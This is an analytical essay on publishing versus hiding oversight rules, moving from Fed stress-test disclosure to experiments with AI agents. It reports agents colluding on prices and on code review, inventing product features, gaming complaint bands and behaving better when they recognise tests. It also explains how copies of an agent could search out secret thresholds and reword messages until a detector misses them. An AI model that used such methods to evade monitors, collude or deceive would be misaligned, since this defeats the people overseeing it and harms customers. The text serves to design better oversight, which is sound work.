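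A regulator can correct the bank's overcaution in the bottom row by making the test easier, without publishing anything. If the model passed 60 per cent of loans instead of half, a bank that stood to lose 6 would make the good loans and still avoid the bad ones, and society would gain 1.82 on average. So overcaution alone doesn't justify disclosure. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may still be best if banks have a large appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little damage. Either condition can make publishing better than secrecy in the middle row. If bad loans earned the bank 5, the threat of losing 4 would no longer deter it from making them, and secrecy would be worth −0.25. If bad loans cost society only 1, publishing would be worth 1.6, compared with 1.4 for secrecy.

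The damage a large bank's failure would cause is a reason to keep the model secret, while a strong appetite for risk is a reason to publish it, so the theory doesn't show which policy suits the biggest American banks. It also compares a secret model with a published one at a single moment, whereas much of the argument at the Fed was about what happens to a published model over the years.

### A published model that nobody updated

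Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee them. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used a stress test to set how much capital they needed. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), an early version of a study, describes the test as "complex and fully disclosed". The government had to take control of both companies in September 2008.

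The later version, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), examines how the regulator modelled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. It finds that the regulator never changed the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing, and that the fall in house prices in the regulator's scenario was too mild.

A secret test with the same two faults would also have underestimated the losses, so disclosure can't be the whole explanation. Disclosure could have made things worse in two ways. First, the companies could have bought the mortgages whose losses the model underestimated, as in the example with two kinds of loan. Showing this would require evidence that, after the regulator published the model, their purchases shifted towards those mortgages more than other buyers' purchases did. Second, disclosure may have discouraged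 the regulator from updating the model, if changing a rule that the companies relied on required a formal process. But a regulator can re-estimate a model every year, or neglect it, whether or not the model is public. The case is therefore strong evidence against freezing a model but much weaker evidence against publishing one.

### The lawsuit, the proposal and the dissent

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comments on major changes to the test, citing developments in administrative law. Groups representing large banks sued it the same month, complaining that opaque models had made capital requirements volatile and sometimes unjustified (Hintze, 2026). The two sides then jointly asked the court to pause the case, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The Fed thus changed course under legal pressure, but no court had ruled that the law required it to. Michelle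 Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (quoted in FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) published its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the scenarios for 2026, and invited comments on all of them. It also proposed to consult the public every year on the scenarios, and on any material change to a model before using it. The Fed could have published its models but kept the power to change them without consultation, which would have let banks see how the test worked without delaying corrections. But the banks had sued for the chance to comment as well as for disclosure.

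Bowman argued from due process, saying that firms should face clear and transparent rules and that capital requirements should be open to public scrutiny, in remarks carried by RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025). This argument holds even if disclosure makes the test somewhat less accurate. Christopher Waller, another governor, expected disclosure to improve the test because outsiders' comments would help the Fed correct its models, according to a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025).

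Michael Barr, who led bank supervision at the Fed until early 2025, voted against publication. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects banks to buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to put on temporary hedges that look good in the test but would be hard to keep in a real crisis. If many banks follow the same models, they may also crowd into the same assets, and a "model monoculture" could leave them worse at spotting risks for themselves. Barr complained that the Fed admitted gaming would increase but did not try to estimate how much capital this would cost. Without that estimate, neither side could show whether the benefits of disclosure outweighed the harm.

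The proposed calendar would limit banks' ability to tailor their assets to the scenario. The Fed would test the balance sheets that banks held on 30 September and publish the draft scenario by 15 October, so a bank would know the models but not the scenario when it chose its assets. This protection is only partial, because the Fed also proposed guides that narrow what a scenario can contain. Barr argued that these guides would make the test easier to game and less able to probe unusual risks.

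Barr also fears a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about errors that lower them, so the models get milder over time. This seems the most serious objection to Waller's argument, because comments could make the models less accurate even if each comment is correct. Suppose a model has five errors that make it too harsh and five that make it too mild, and they roughly cancel out. If banks get the Fed to correct only the first five, the model will have fewer errors but will be too mild. Comments from people with the opposite interest would help, but few of them have as much at stake as banks do, or as many analysts.

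Barr and the banks agree that banks would hold less capital if the Fed published its models, but they disagree about whether that is good. A bank that thinks its requirement could be anywhere between 7 and 9 per cent may hold 9 to be safe. If it can predict a requirement of 8, it will hold less. Barr sees the loss of that extra capital as a danger. But if 9 per cent is the right amount, the Fed could publish its models and require 9. Secrecy leads banks to hold capital that the Fed has not openly justified, and it works only as long as they guess cautiously.

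Barr also objected that the new models were milder. He calculated that the new loan, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed said a new income model would largely offset this, but Barr doubted the offset would last because the model relied on banks' own estimates. The Fed could also have adopted milder models in secret, and disclosure at least lets outsiders check who is right.

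### What the Fed decided in 2026

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized that year's stress test scenarios and froze banks' capital buffers until 2027, so that it could calculate the next buffers with models that took public comments into account. It ran the 2026 test mostly on the 2025 models. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported projected losses of $708 billion and a projected overall fall in capital of 1.6 percentage points, but the results did not change any bank's buffer.

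Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, took the freeze as proof that consultation was already making the test stagnate. The freeze does show that consultation can delay an update by a year, but the Fed was opening all its models to comment at once, and later rounds should cover only the changes. The final scenarios were very similar to the drafts, but Federal Reserve staff had reduced the shocks to certain securities and commodities, which is a small sign of the ratchet. The Fed was also using newer data, so we can't tell how much the banks' comments contributed to the reductions.

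The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the changes on 30 September 2026. The vote was 6 to 1, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. A fuller account by Bao, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, says that the final rules largely follow the proposals:

- **Consultation.** The Fed will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.
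- **Two market shocks.** Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of sudden price moves, and the one with the larger loss will count.
- **Averaging.** From 2028 a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two tests. The Fed chose this date so that the average would include only models that had been through public comment.

The second market shock should make gaming harder, since a hedge that pays off when interest rates jump will usually lose money when they drop. With averaging, a bank that makes its books look safer for a single test gets only half the benefit in that year's buffer, but a bank that does so every year gets all of it. The Fed expects the rules to make requirements about 50 per cent less volatile. This is consistent with test results in different years being unrelated, in which case averaging two of them halves the typical change from one year to the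 next. Averaging also makes the buffer react more slowly. If a bank's projected fall in capital goes from 3 to 5 per cent, its buffer will at first reflect only 4. *Smoothing the Stress Test*, a policy note from the Levy Economics Institute (2026), objects that averaging makes requirements less volatile without making banks less fragile.

Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions of the final version came from public comments. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, which lobby for banks, said that openness would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital. Barr cast the only vote against. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set banks' capital requirements and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding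 weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

On the day of the vote, the Fed opened another consultation, on a revised model of banks' non-interest income. The buffers have not yet changed, so there is no record of how the published models work in practice. But banks have been able to read the models since October 2025, so researchers could already check whether banks have shifted towards assets whose losses the models underestimate.

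### Due process and revision for AI agents

If a public regulator can block an AI agent because of a test score, the company that built it can demand to see the test, as the banks did. The agent has no such legal claim, and a company that tests its own agents owes nobody an explanation under administrative law. Due process therefore supports showing the test to the firm that bears the consequences, although that firm also has the most to gain from gaming it.

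As a compromise, an overseer could publish its rules and revise them regularly, but it would have to revise them faster than firms can learn to exploit them. Yearly updates may be enough for large banks, which need time to move billions into loans whose risk the model underestimates. An AI developer might retrain an agent on a published test within days, and if fixing a known gap took a year of consultation, the developer could exploit it for most of that year. The overseer could consult on the general method and publish it, but refit the model to new data or replace the test questions without consulting first. It would explain those changes afterwards, when firms could still challenge them.

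Kydland and Prescott's advice to make rules slow to change suits the overseer's response, but the detector that triggers it gets worse if it stays the same while agents learn to avoid it. An overseer could commit to the response for years and update the detector every month, as long as someone independent checks that the overseer isn't quietly relaxing the detector to avoid having to act.

Appel's suggestion would separate two jobs that the Fed does with one test. An overseer could set penalties with a published test and run secret, changing tests that carry no automatic penalty. If an agent did well on the published test and badly on the secret ones, the overseer would have reason to suspect gaming and could fix the published test before using it again.

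## Experiments with AI agents under announced rules

Drivers, depositors and currency traders all reacted to what they expected an overseer to do. AI agents may react differently, since they can calculate faster than people but sometimes ignore what they have just read. Researchers have started to test this by putting AI agents in charge of simulated bank accounts, firms and shops. To show what publishing a rule achieves, an experiment has to compare agents that know the rule with agents that don't, while the overseer enforces it equally on both. Otherwise the penalties, rather than the announcement, could explain a change in behaviour.

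### Runs with no overseer

Fu and colleagues found that language models caused runs on viable banks. They gave fifteen simulated depositors twelve chances each to withdraw. Each depositor could see its own account and the bank's state as of the previous round, but couldn't talk to the others. The bank failed in 77 per cent of trials, with five trials for each of seven models. They also had eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets would pay out later. The borrower defaulted in 83 per cent of trials, nearly always before any of its assets had matured.

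They then let the agents make promises. The simulation enforced every promise, so an agent that had promised to stay couldn't leave.

| What depositors or lenders could do | Bank failures | Borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Only stay or leave | 77% | 83% |
| Accept a bonus for promising to stay | 46% | 49% |
| Promise to stay without a bonus, if the bank or borrower asked | 29% | 37% |
| Form a coalition whose members promise to stay | 26% | 43% |

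None of these arrangements is a backstop. The bonus was almost the reverse of one, because the bank paid it only if it survived. It also added to the bank's debts. In the global game, if the cost of staying is 4 and the return is 10, a payment of 2 in a crisis lowers the run threshold from 0.4 to 0.25. If agents receive the same 2 only when there is no crisis, the return rises to 12 and the threshold falls only to 0.33. This may help explain why the bonus was less effective than the unpaid promises, although the bank also offered it sparingly.

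Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Coalitions reduced bank failures from five in five runs to none for both Claude Sonnet and GLM, but one of the GPT models still failed every time. An overseer that tested a rule on one model would learn little about how another would respond.

When agents had committed more than 45 per cent of the funds within three rounds, 82 per cent of runs succeeded, compared with 37 per cent when they had committed 10 per cent or less. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap, since models that promise funds early may also be slower to withdraw. But if early promises do deter other agents from withdrawing, an overseer's guarantee would also have to come before the first withdrawals.

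In the preliminary paper *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so investors can run on it much as depositors run on a bank.

Some of the investors used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. They were much quicker to leave a fund that held risky bonds than one that held shares, even under the same economic conditions. The language models, which reasoned from a description of the situation, behaved the same with either type of asset. When selling assets was not too costly, they rarely left unless leaving was efficient. When selling was very costly, they failed to coordinate if conditions were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

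Anand and colleagues didn't include an overseer, but their comparison is relevant to publishing rules. For a guarantee to cost nothing because everyone believes it, the agents must be able to understand it. A language model can read about a guarantee and take it into account before a crisis, whereas a Q-learning program of this kind doesn't read announcements. A guarantee would affect the program only after it had experienced the payments many times, or if its developers had trained it in a simulation that included them.

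### Fines in a market with two firms

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested an overseer that punishes collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to make of two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs were the reverse. If the price starts at 100 and falls steadily as output rises, normal competition would give each firm about 64 per cent of the market for the product it makes more cheaply. The firms can earn more by dividing the market, with each making almost all of one product. An outcome counts as severe if, for instance, concentration is more than 80 per cent above the competitive level, which here means that one firm makes more than about 98 per cent of a product.

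The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rule. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion and market division and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms, but nobody enforced the prohibition. In the third, software issued warnings, then took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, and could finally suspend the firm.

| Outcome | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rule |
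|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition had very little effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The enforced rule worked much better, reducing collusion for all six models and pairs of models.

But the announcement alone did not deter the firms. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. If the announcement had deterred the firms, the software would have had almost no reason to act. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, so most of what the firms did after the announcement followed a sanction against them or their rival. Some of the warnings and fines may have been false alarms, because firms with different costs specialise to some extent even when they compete, though the researchers set the detector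 to keep false alarms rare.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put the complete rule in a public file, but the notices in the firms' prompts left out the numerical thresholds, so the firms knew how the overseer would respond but not exactly what would trigger a response. Each firm learned which kinds of behaviour the overseer monitored, whether it was under review, what it had paid so far and how many clean rounds it needed to recover.

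Publishing the thresholds might have weakened the rule. A fined firm couldn't recover until an index of market concentration had fallen to 0.65. A firm can meet this condition while making 77 per cent of the market's total output of its cheaper product, well above the competitive share of 64 per cent. Firms that knew the threshold could have stayed just within it, as French employers do by stopping at 49 workers.

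It is also unclear how much customers gained. The researchers measured collusion with the same indices of concentration and specialisation that the overseer used to detect it, and the notices included instructions to diversify. A firm could therefore improve its score without competing harder. The firms' total profit fell by 16 per cent, but the fines may account for some of that. The prices customers paid would be a better test.

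### Odds that agents read and disregarded

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), language models earned points called karma by choosing internet memes to post. The prompt included a warning that an offensive meme had a 30 per cent chance of being removed, with a penalty for removal. It didn't include the size of the penalty or label the offensive memes.

The agent lost 4 points if the overseer removed a meme that would have earned 6. An offensive meme therefore earned 3 points on average, half as much as a harmless one with the same basic appeal. The ten models still chose harmful memes 26 to 79 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the researchers put them under financial pressure.

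Sakib and colleagues conclude that removing harmful memes doesn't deter agents from choosing them, partly because agents picked a harmful meme 63.3 per cent of the time after a removal and only 34.5 per cent of the time after a round without a removal. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents that choose harmful memes more often have more of them removed. Suppose one agent always has a 90 per cent chance of choosing a harmful meme, another always has a 20 per cent chance, and the overseer removes 30 per cent of harmful memes. Harmful choices then follow 77 per cent of removals but only 51 per cent of the other rounds, although neither agent has reacted to the removals.

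Changing the odds of removal gives better evidence. When the researchers raised the odds to 50 per cent and told the agents, harmful choices didn't fall. They rose from 30.3 to 36.4 per cent without pressure and from 40.4 to 42.6 per cent with it, though both increases could be due to chance. In another comparison, lowering the odds from 30 to 20 per cent led agents under pressure to choose harmful memes 8 to 17 percentage points more often, so agents didn't ignore the odds altogether.

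At a 20 per cent chance of removal, harmful memes were already the worse choice in every event. Agents that chose them anyway had misjudged what they would earn, and a higher risk of removal doesn't necessarily correct that mistake. An overseer might do better to publish the average earnings of harmful and harmless posts, which would show agents directly that breaking the rule earns less.

Calmly announcing a different rule, that agents would be out of the game if they missed their karma target, raised harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 per cent. A higher target without this rule had no clear effect, and neither did threatening language. Overseers and companies often set minimum results for agents as well as limits on harm, and penalising agents for missing the minimum can undo some of the limits' effect.

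Agents may also focus more on the general kind of situation than on its details. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and can put them into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so each contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor with less. In one version of the game, players can pay to punish each other, though this punishment comes from peers rather than an overseer.

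The models in the experiment, all from the Qwen 2.5 family, contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But they didn't contribute less in the last round, even though the prompt identified it as the last and nobody could respond to their choice any more. Teo infers that they recognised the type of game and played to suit it, without working out what the current round implied. Agents like these might respond to learning that an overseer exists but hardly at all to whether the fine is 35 or 75 per cent of profit.

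More capable agents will probably pay more attention to a rule's details. Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models do stop cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end. An overseer that tests a detailed public rule on a weak model could conclude that agents don't exploit the details, and then find that a stronger model does.

### The same penalty, with and without an explanation

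*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closer to separating a penalty from what agents know about it. Two agents each check a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's work. Under the rule, an agent may accept only after reading the complete record of the other's work. The record never fits in the short messages the agents can exchange, so the rule requires them to reject every time.

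The agents still earned 10 points for a correct verdict, and since the work was usually right, accepting it usually earned them. All the agents had read the rule, but nobody enforced it, and many pairs drifted into accepting each other's work based on a summary. Cahyono counts this as collusion once both agents do it. It is a mild form, because a summary is reasonable evidence and no agent could have approved good work without breaking the rule.

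Cahyono saved the histories of fifteen colluding pairs of agents for each of three models, then continued each history under different conditions. In two of the conditions, each improper acceptance carried a 10-point penalty. Some agents saw only a lower reward, while others also got a message that named the breach and the penalty.

| Model | Both accept, no penalty | Both accept, unexplained penalty | Both accept, explained penalty |
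|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

Explaining what the sanction was for made it much more effective on GPT-6-Luna, which colluded less in all fifteen histories. The effect on DeepSeek was smaller, and the effect on Gemini could be due to chance.

This still isn't a test of publishing a rule in advance. The agents already knew what they were supposed to do, and they received the message only after they had broken the rule. The message may have taught them that improper acceptances caused the loss, or just reminded them of the rule. Testing a message without a penalty would help distinguish these explanations.

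The penalty was also too small to make collusion worse for the pair than following the rule. Suppose each agent's work is right 95 per cent of the time. An agent earns points both for its own verdict and for its partner's verdict on its work, so each earns 19 on average if both accept and 1 if both reject. With the penalty, each still earns 9 if both accept. An agent would earn slightly more by rejecting while its partner kept accepting, but it would end up with fewer points if its partner then started to reject as well. The penalty would have to be above 18 for both agents to do better by following the rule.

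Once established, collusion often continued without rewards. After Cahyono told the agents that the rewards had ended, the pairs still accepted each other's work in 56, 100 and 97 per cent of episodes, in the order of the table. Pairs that had never received rewards never colluded. Replacing one agent in a pair stopped joint acceptance while there was no reward, because the new agent followed the rule, but the remaining agent often kept accepting work improperly.

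Two changes did end the collusion in every case: erasing both agents' memories, and repairing the channel so that complete records could get through. After the repair, the agents read the records and accepted only 2 of the 135 pieces of faulty work that Cahyono had planted.

Agents already in operation may therefore keep acting on what they remember after an overseer announces a rule, even if the new incentives are right. The overseer could publish the rule before the agents start, or clear their memories when it announces the rule. It should also check whether honest agents can follow the rule at all. The strength of the habit varies, though. In a small trial with five pairs searching databases, the notice that rewards had ended almost stopped GPT-6-Luna from colluding.

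### Sellers and a tolerance for complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, study the harder case of an overseer that often can't see violations. Language models wrote product listings for an online marketplace and competed for buyers. Although they were told to be honest, they invented product features at rates of 63 to 80 per cent under competitive pressure. The marketplace couldn't check the claims and received only complaints, some of them unfounded.

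Its rule lowers a seller's reputation, and therefore sales, when complaints exceed a tolerance band. The band is meant to protect honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The penalty for each complaint above the band is larger for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers trust them and are less likely to notice a false claim.

The agents made up far less when lying damaged their reputation than when their reputation stayed high whatever they did. But this restraint depended on a short reminder, sent whenever an agent's score fell, to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. Yang and colleagues found that the reminder led agents to reason about correcting themselves, while merely stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not. As with GPT-6-Luna, information that arrived with a loss seems to have had more effect than a rule the agent could have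 read beforehand.

A seller can also game a tolerance band by lying only enough to stay within it. When the researchers told agents to exploit the band, the agents overshot it. An agent that could calculate exactly would do better. In an example with partly invented numbers, 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the band ends at a complaint rate of 7.5 per cent, and half of the buyers misled by a seller with the lowest rating complain. That seller can mislead about 6 per cent of its buyers without penalty.

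A top-rated seller can mislead many more buyers without penalty. Yang and colleagues base their penalty on the assumption that misled buyers complain about 4.6 times less often when the seller has the best possible reputation. In the example, only 11 per cent of them would complain, so the seller could mislead about 43 per cent of its buyers and stay within the band. The tougher penalty for trusted sellers doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to complaints above the band.

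A marketplace could narrow the band of complaint rates it tolerates for sellers with many sales, whose rates vary less by chance. If it hid the edge of the band, an agent would have to search for it and would lose reputation while searching, but a seller with hundreds of accounts could spread that loss across them. Current agents are bad at landing close to the edge, which gives some protection, but an overseer shouldn't count on that lasting.

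### Letting agents see one another

People sometimes use "transparency" both for an overseer publishing its own rule and for an overseer letting agents inspect one another's instructions, programs or past actions. These two practices can have opposite effects on collusion.

Suppose two sellers each use a program to choose a price once. They earn 10 each if both charge a high price and 5 each if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. A seller that can't see the other's program charges the low price, because that earns more whatever the other does. But when each program can read the other before choosing, both sellers can use one that charges the high price if the other program is identical and the low price otherwise. A seller that switched to a different program would then earn at most 5 instead of 10, so neither switches, and customers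 pay the high price. This works even if the sellers deal only once and never talk to each other.

In experiments from November 2026, agents also colluded more when they could see more of each other's programs. This is not an argument against publishing the overseer's rule, because a seller cannot learn from that rule whether its rival will keep the price high.

In a bank run, seeing what others have promised can help everyone. One depositor in Fu and colleagues' experiment, a Claude Sonnet agent that had made no promise, put its chance of withdrawing at only 5 per cent and cited the amount others had certifiably committed. Visibility between agents helps them coordinate, so an overseer should want more of it where coordination protects people and less where coordination harms them. In either case, the overseer can inspect the agents' programs without showing them to rivals.

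Some experiments mix the two kinds of openness. The notices that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sent to each firm included the other firm's regulatory status. A firm could learn from this that its rival was paying fines and might soon change course, which would help it decide whether to keep dividing the market.

### The missing experiment

The four experiments in which an overseer imposes a penalty differ in what agents knew before they acted.

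| Experiment | What agents knew beforehand | Enforced response | Closest thing to a hidden rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | What the overseer monitored and the possible penalties, but no thresholds | Warnings, fines and suspensions | None |
| Sakib and colleagues | The chance of removal and that it carried a penalty | Random removal and loss of karma | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Their own rating and, in some prompts, the rule behind it | Loss of reputation | Prompts that left the rule out |
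| Cahyono | How to behave, but not the penalty | Loss of 10 points | A penalty with no explanation |

None of them publishes and hides the separate parts of a rule while keeping enforcement the same. The market with two firms would be a good place to do it, because its rule already has clear parts. The experiment would need at least five groups:

| Group | What firms know before the first round | Does the overseer act? |
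|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | No |
| Words only | The fines and the exact thresholds | No |
| Hidden rule | Nothing | Yes |
| Published response | The fines, but not the thresholds | Yes |
| Fully published rule | The fines and the exact thresholds | Yes |

If the firms collude less under the published response than under the hidden rule, the announcement deters them. If they then collude more under the fully published rule, or cluster just inside the thresholds, publishing the trigger has helped them game it. The "words only" group would show how much of the effect comes from reading about fines that are never imposed. Every group should get a prompt of about the same length, with neutral text replacing any omitted rule.

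Firms in the hidden group will start to work out the rule after their first fine, so the rounds before it give the cleanest comparison with firms that were told the rule. With the existing detector, the first fine takes effect around the fifth round, which leaves only a few such rounds. Researchers could get more of them by running many short markets with fresh agents instead of a few long ones.

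They would also need more runs. An experiment needs about 160 markets in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between severe collusion in 5.6 per cent of markets and in 15 per cent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used 90 in each. Cahyono's method of continuing the same saved history under several conditions would reduce the number needed, because it removes differences between pairs of agents. It would also let researchers announce the rule to agents that already collude and compare them with fresh ones.

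The researchers should measure the harm with something the overseer's detector doesn't use, such as the prices customers pay, and count how often the overseer punishes firms that are competing normally. They should include several models, because the models differed so much in their responses to coalitions and to Cahyono's explanation. Agents that recognise the test might also behave better than they would in a real market.

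Finally, the experiment should record what agents expect when nobody has told them the rule. Models are trained on a lot of text about competition law, so an agent in the hidden group might already expect its firm to be fined, and publishing the rule would then change little. Asking an agent what it expects could make it more cautious, but researchers can ask a copy instead and let the original continue.

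## Whether a rule can be kept secret from AI agents, and what secrecy costs

An experiment that hides a rule from some agents works only if those agents haven't learned the rule elsewhere. Outside experiments, an overseer that wants to keep a rule secret has the same problem. It has to stop agents from learning the rule, keep it hidden once it starts to affect them, and gain more from the secrecy than it loses. All of this is harder with AI agents than with people, mainly because AI agents read so much and can share what they find out.

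### What agents have already read

A language model may have been trained on a regulator's manual before anyone deployed it, whereas a human trader has to look for the manual. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests, lists public information from the internet among the training data and gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff. That data could include anything Anthropic had published by then about its tests of earlier models. Agents that can search the web can also read newer documents. Anthropic's crawler obeys a website's request not to be crawled, but that request doesn't cover copies and news reports on other sites.

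Anthropic found a case of this in 2025. Researchers had published transcripts of an experiment in which they gave Claude an invented account of its training, involving a food company called Jones Foods. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, an early version of that model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods or repeated other invented details about how Anthropic trains its models. The odd name made this leak easy to notice, but a realistic number for a threshold would not have stood out.

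A model may not be able to recall a document that was in its training data. It will probably recall a threshold that hundreds of news stories repeat, but it may not recall one that appears once in a 300-page report. An overseer can test this by questioning the model with web search turned off, though a model that fails to produce the number in one conversation may still produce it in another. It is safer to assume that agents can learn anything an overseer publishes for citizens. An overseer can reasonably hope to keep a document secret from agents if only a few auditors can open it.

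### Finding a secret threshold

Agents can also discover a secret rule by trial and error. Suppose a payment company blocks every transfer above a secret limit, which could be anywhere from 0 to 10,000 euros. An agent first tries to transfer 5,000. If the transfer goes through, the agent tries 7,500 next; if not, it tries 2,500. Each trial halves the range in which the limit could lie, so after ten trials the agent knows the limit to within about 10 euros.

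About half of these trials end in a block. If the company closes the account after each block, the agent has to search more cautiously. An agent with only one account must start at the bottom of the range and work upward, because the first block ends its testing.

| Accounts the agent can afford to lose in ten trials | How closely it can be sure of finding the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 909 euros |
| 2 | 179 euros |
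| 3 | 57 euros |
| 10 | 10 euros |

A penalty for each failed trial therefore protects the secret much better than silence does. But copies of one agent can share the results and the losses. The halving search uses up about five accounts on average, so if an account is worth 200 euros and a thousand copies split the cost, each pays 1 euro.

The company could instead draw a new limit for every transfer, anywhere between 4,000 and 8,000 euros, so that there is no fixed limit to find. Agents will eventually work out the range, but as with random checks, knowing the odds doesn't reveal the next draw. An agent that wants to move as much money as possible does best by sending 4,000, since a transfer of 5,000 gets through three times in four and so moves only 3,750 on average. If the company instead fixed the limit at 6,000, the average of the random limits, agents that found it could send 6,000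 every time. But random limits also block a quarter of honest transfers of 5,000 euros, and customers can't see why theirs failed when an identical one went through last week.

Two other measures slow the search without treating identical transfers differently from day to day. The overseer can give each account its own fixed limit, so that copies can pool only what they know about the range of limits. It can also respond a week late, so that ten trials in a row take ten weeks. However, a thousand copies could still each try a different amount at once, and the overseer has to tolerate a week of violations.

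*Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a real platform, AITRAP, where 22 AI agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. Together, participants worked out most of the conditions for one bonus in three days by looking for cases that contradicted each new guess. They had public data on every step and help from the platform's code, which agents under a secret rule would lack. Even so, they never explained why some steps that met all the known conditions earned no bonus.

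### Secrets that are easy to replace

Cryptographers have long assumed that designs leak. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system. Under this rule, now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, only the key should have to be secret, and it should be easy to change. Random checks fit the principle well because the procedure and the odds serve as the design, and each day's draw serves as a key that the overseer replaces the next morning.

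A fixed threshold is hard to keep secret because a wrong guess also reveals whether to go higher or lower, which may rule out half the possibilities. By comparison, a wrong guess at a four-digit code rules out only one possibility in 10,000.

The principle has limits for detectors, because they make mistakes that an agent can find if it knows how they work. A good cipher doesn't have this weakness, since knowing its design doesn't help anyone read a message without the key. If a classifier misses 5 per cent of messages about price fixing, an agent that can't see the classifier has a 95 per cent chance of being caught on its first attempt. An agent with its own copy could reword the message until a version passed, which would take about 20 tries on average, and send only that version. Hiding a detector therefore provides real protection, as long as each failed attempt has consequences for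 the agent. An overseer should still prepare for a leak by having a replacement ready and by not relying on any single detector to prevent serious harm.

### Agents that recognise a test

A hidden check also fails if the agent can tell that one is under way, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed that it was being tested during a somewhat clumsy check of whether it would flatter people's political views, and asked the evaluators to be honest about their intentions. The same month, Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company explained that the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and that it suspected the model had noticed in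 other cases without saying so.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43 per cent of audit transcripts scored high for evaluation awareness, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. A high score means that tools for reading the model's internal activity linked its awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. The score doesn't show whether the choice was better or worse than it would have been without that awareness, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this.

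In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result tentative because the work took a couple of days and used a single, very obvious trap. If it holds up, newer agents behave better when they are told they are being tested, much as the air in some American counties was cleaner on the days when the monitors were running.

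Good behaviour in tests is then weaker evidence of alignment. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and said that, because the model recognised tests more often, its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

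In the two-site example, a check at site A had to be more than 40 per cent likely to deter the agent. Suppose the agent recognises half of the checks and behaves during them. On days when it doesn't recognise a check, the chance of one is lower than the published odds, so the overseer has to raise those odds to 57 per cent to deter it. If the agent recognises nine checks in ten, the odds have to be 87 per cent.

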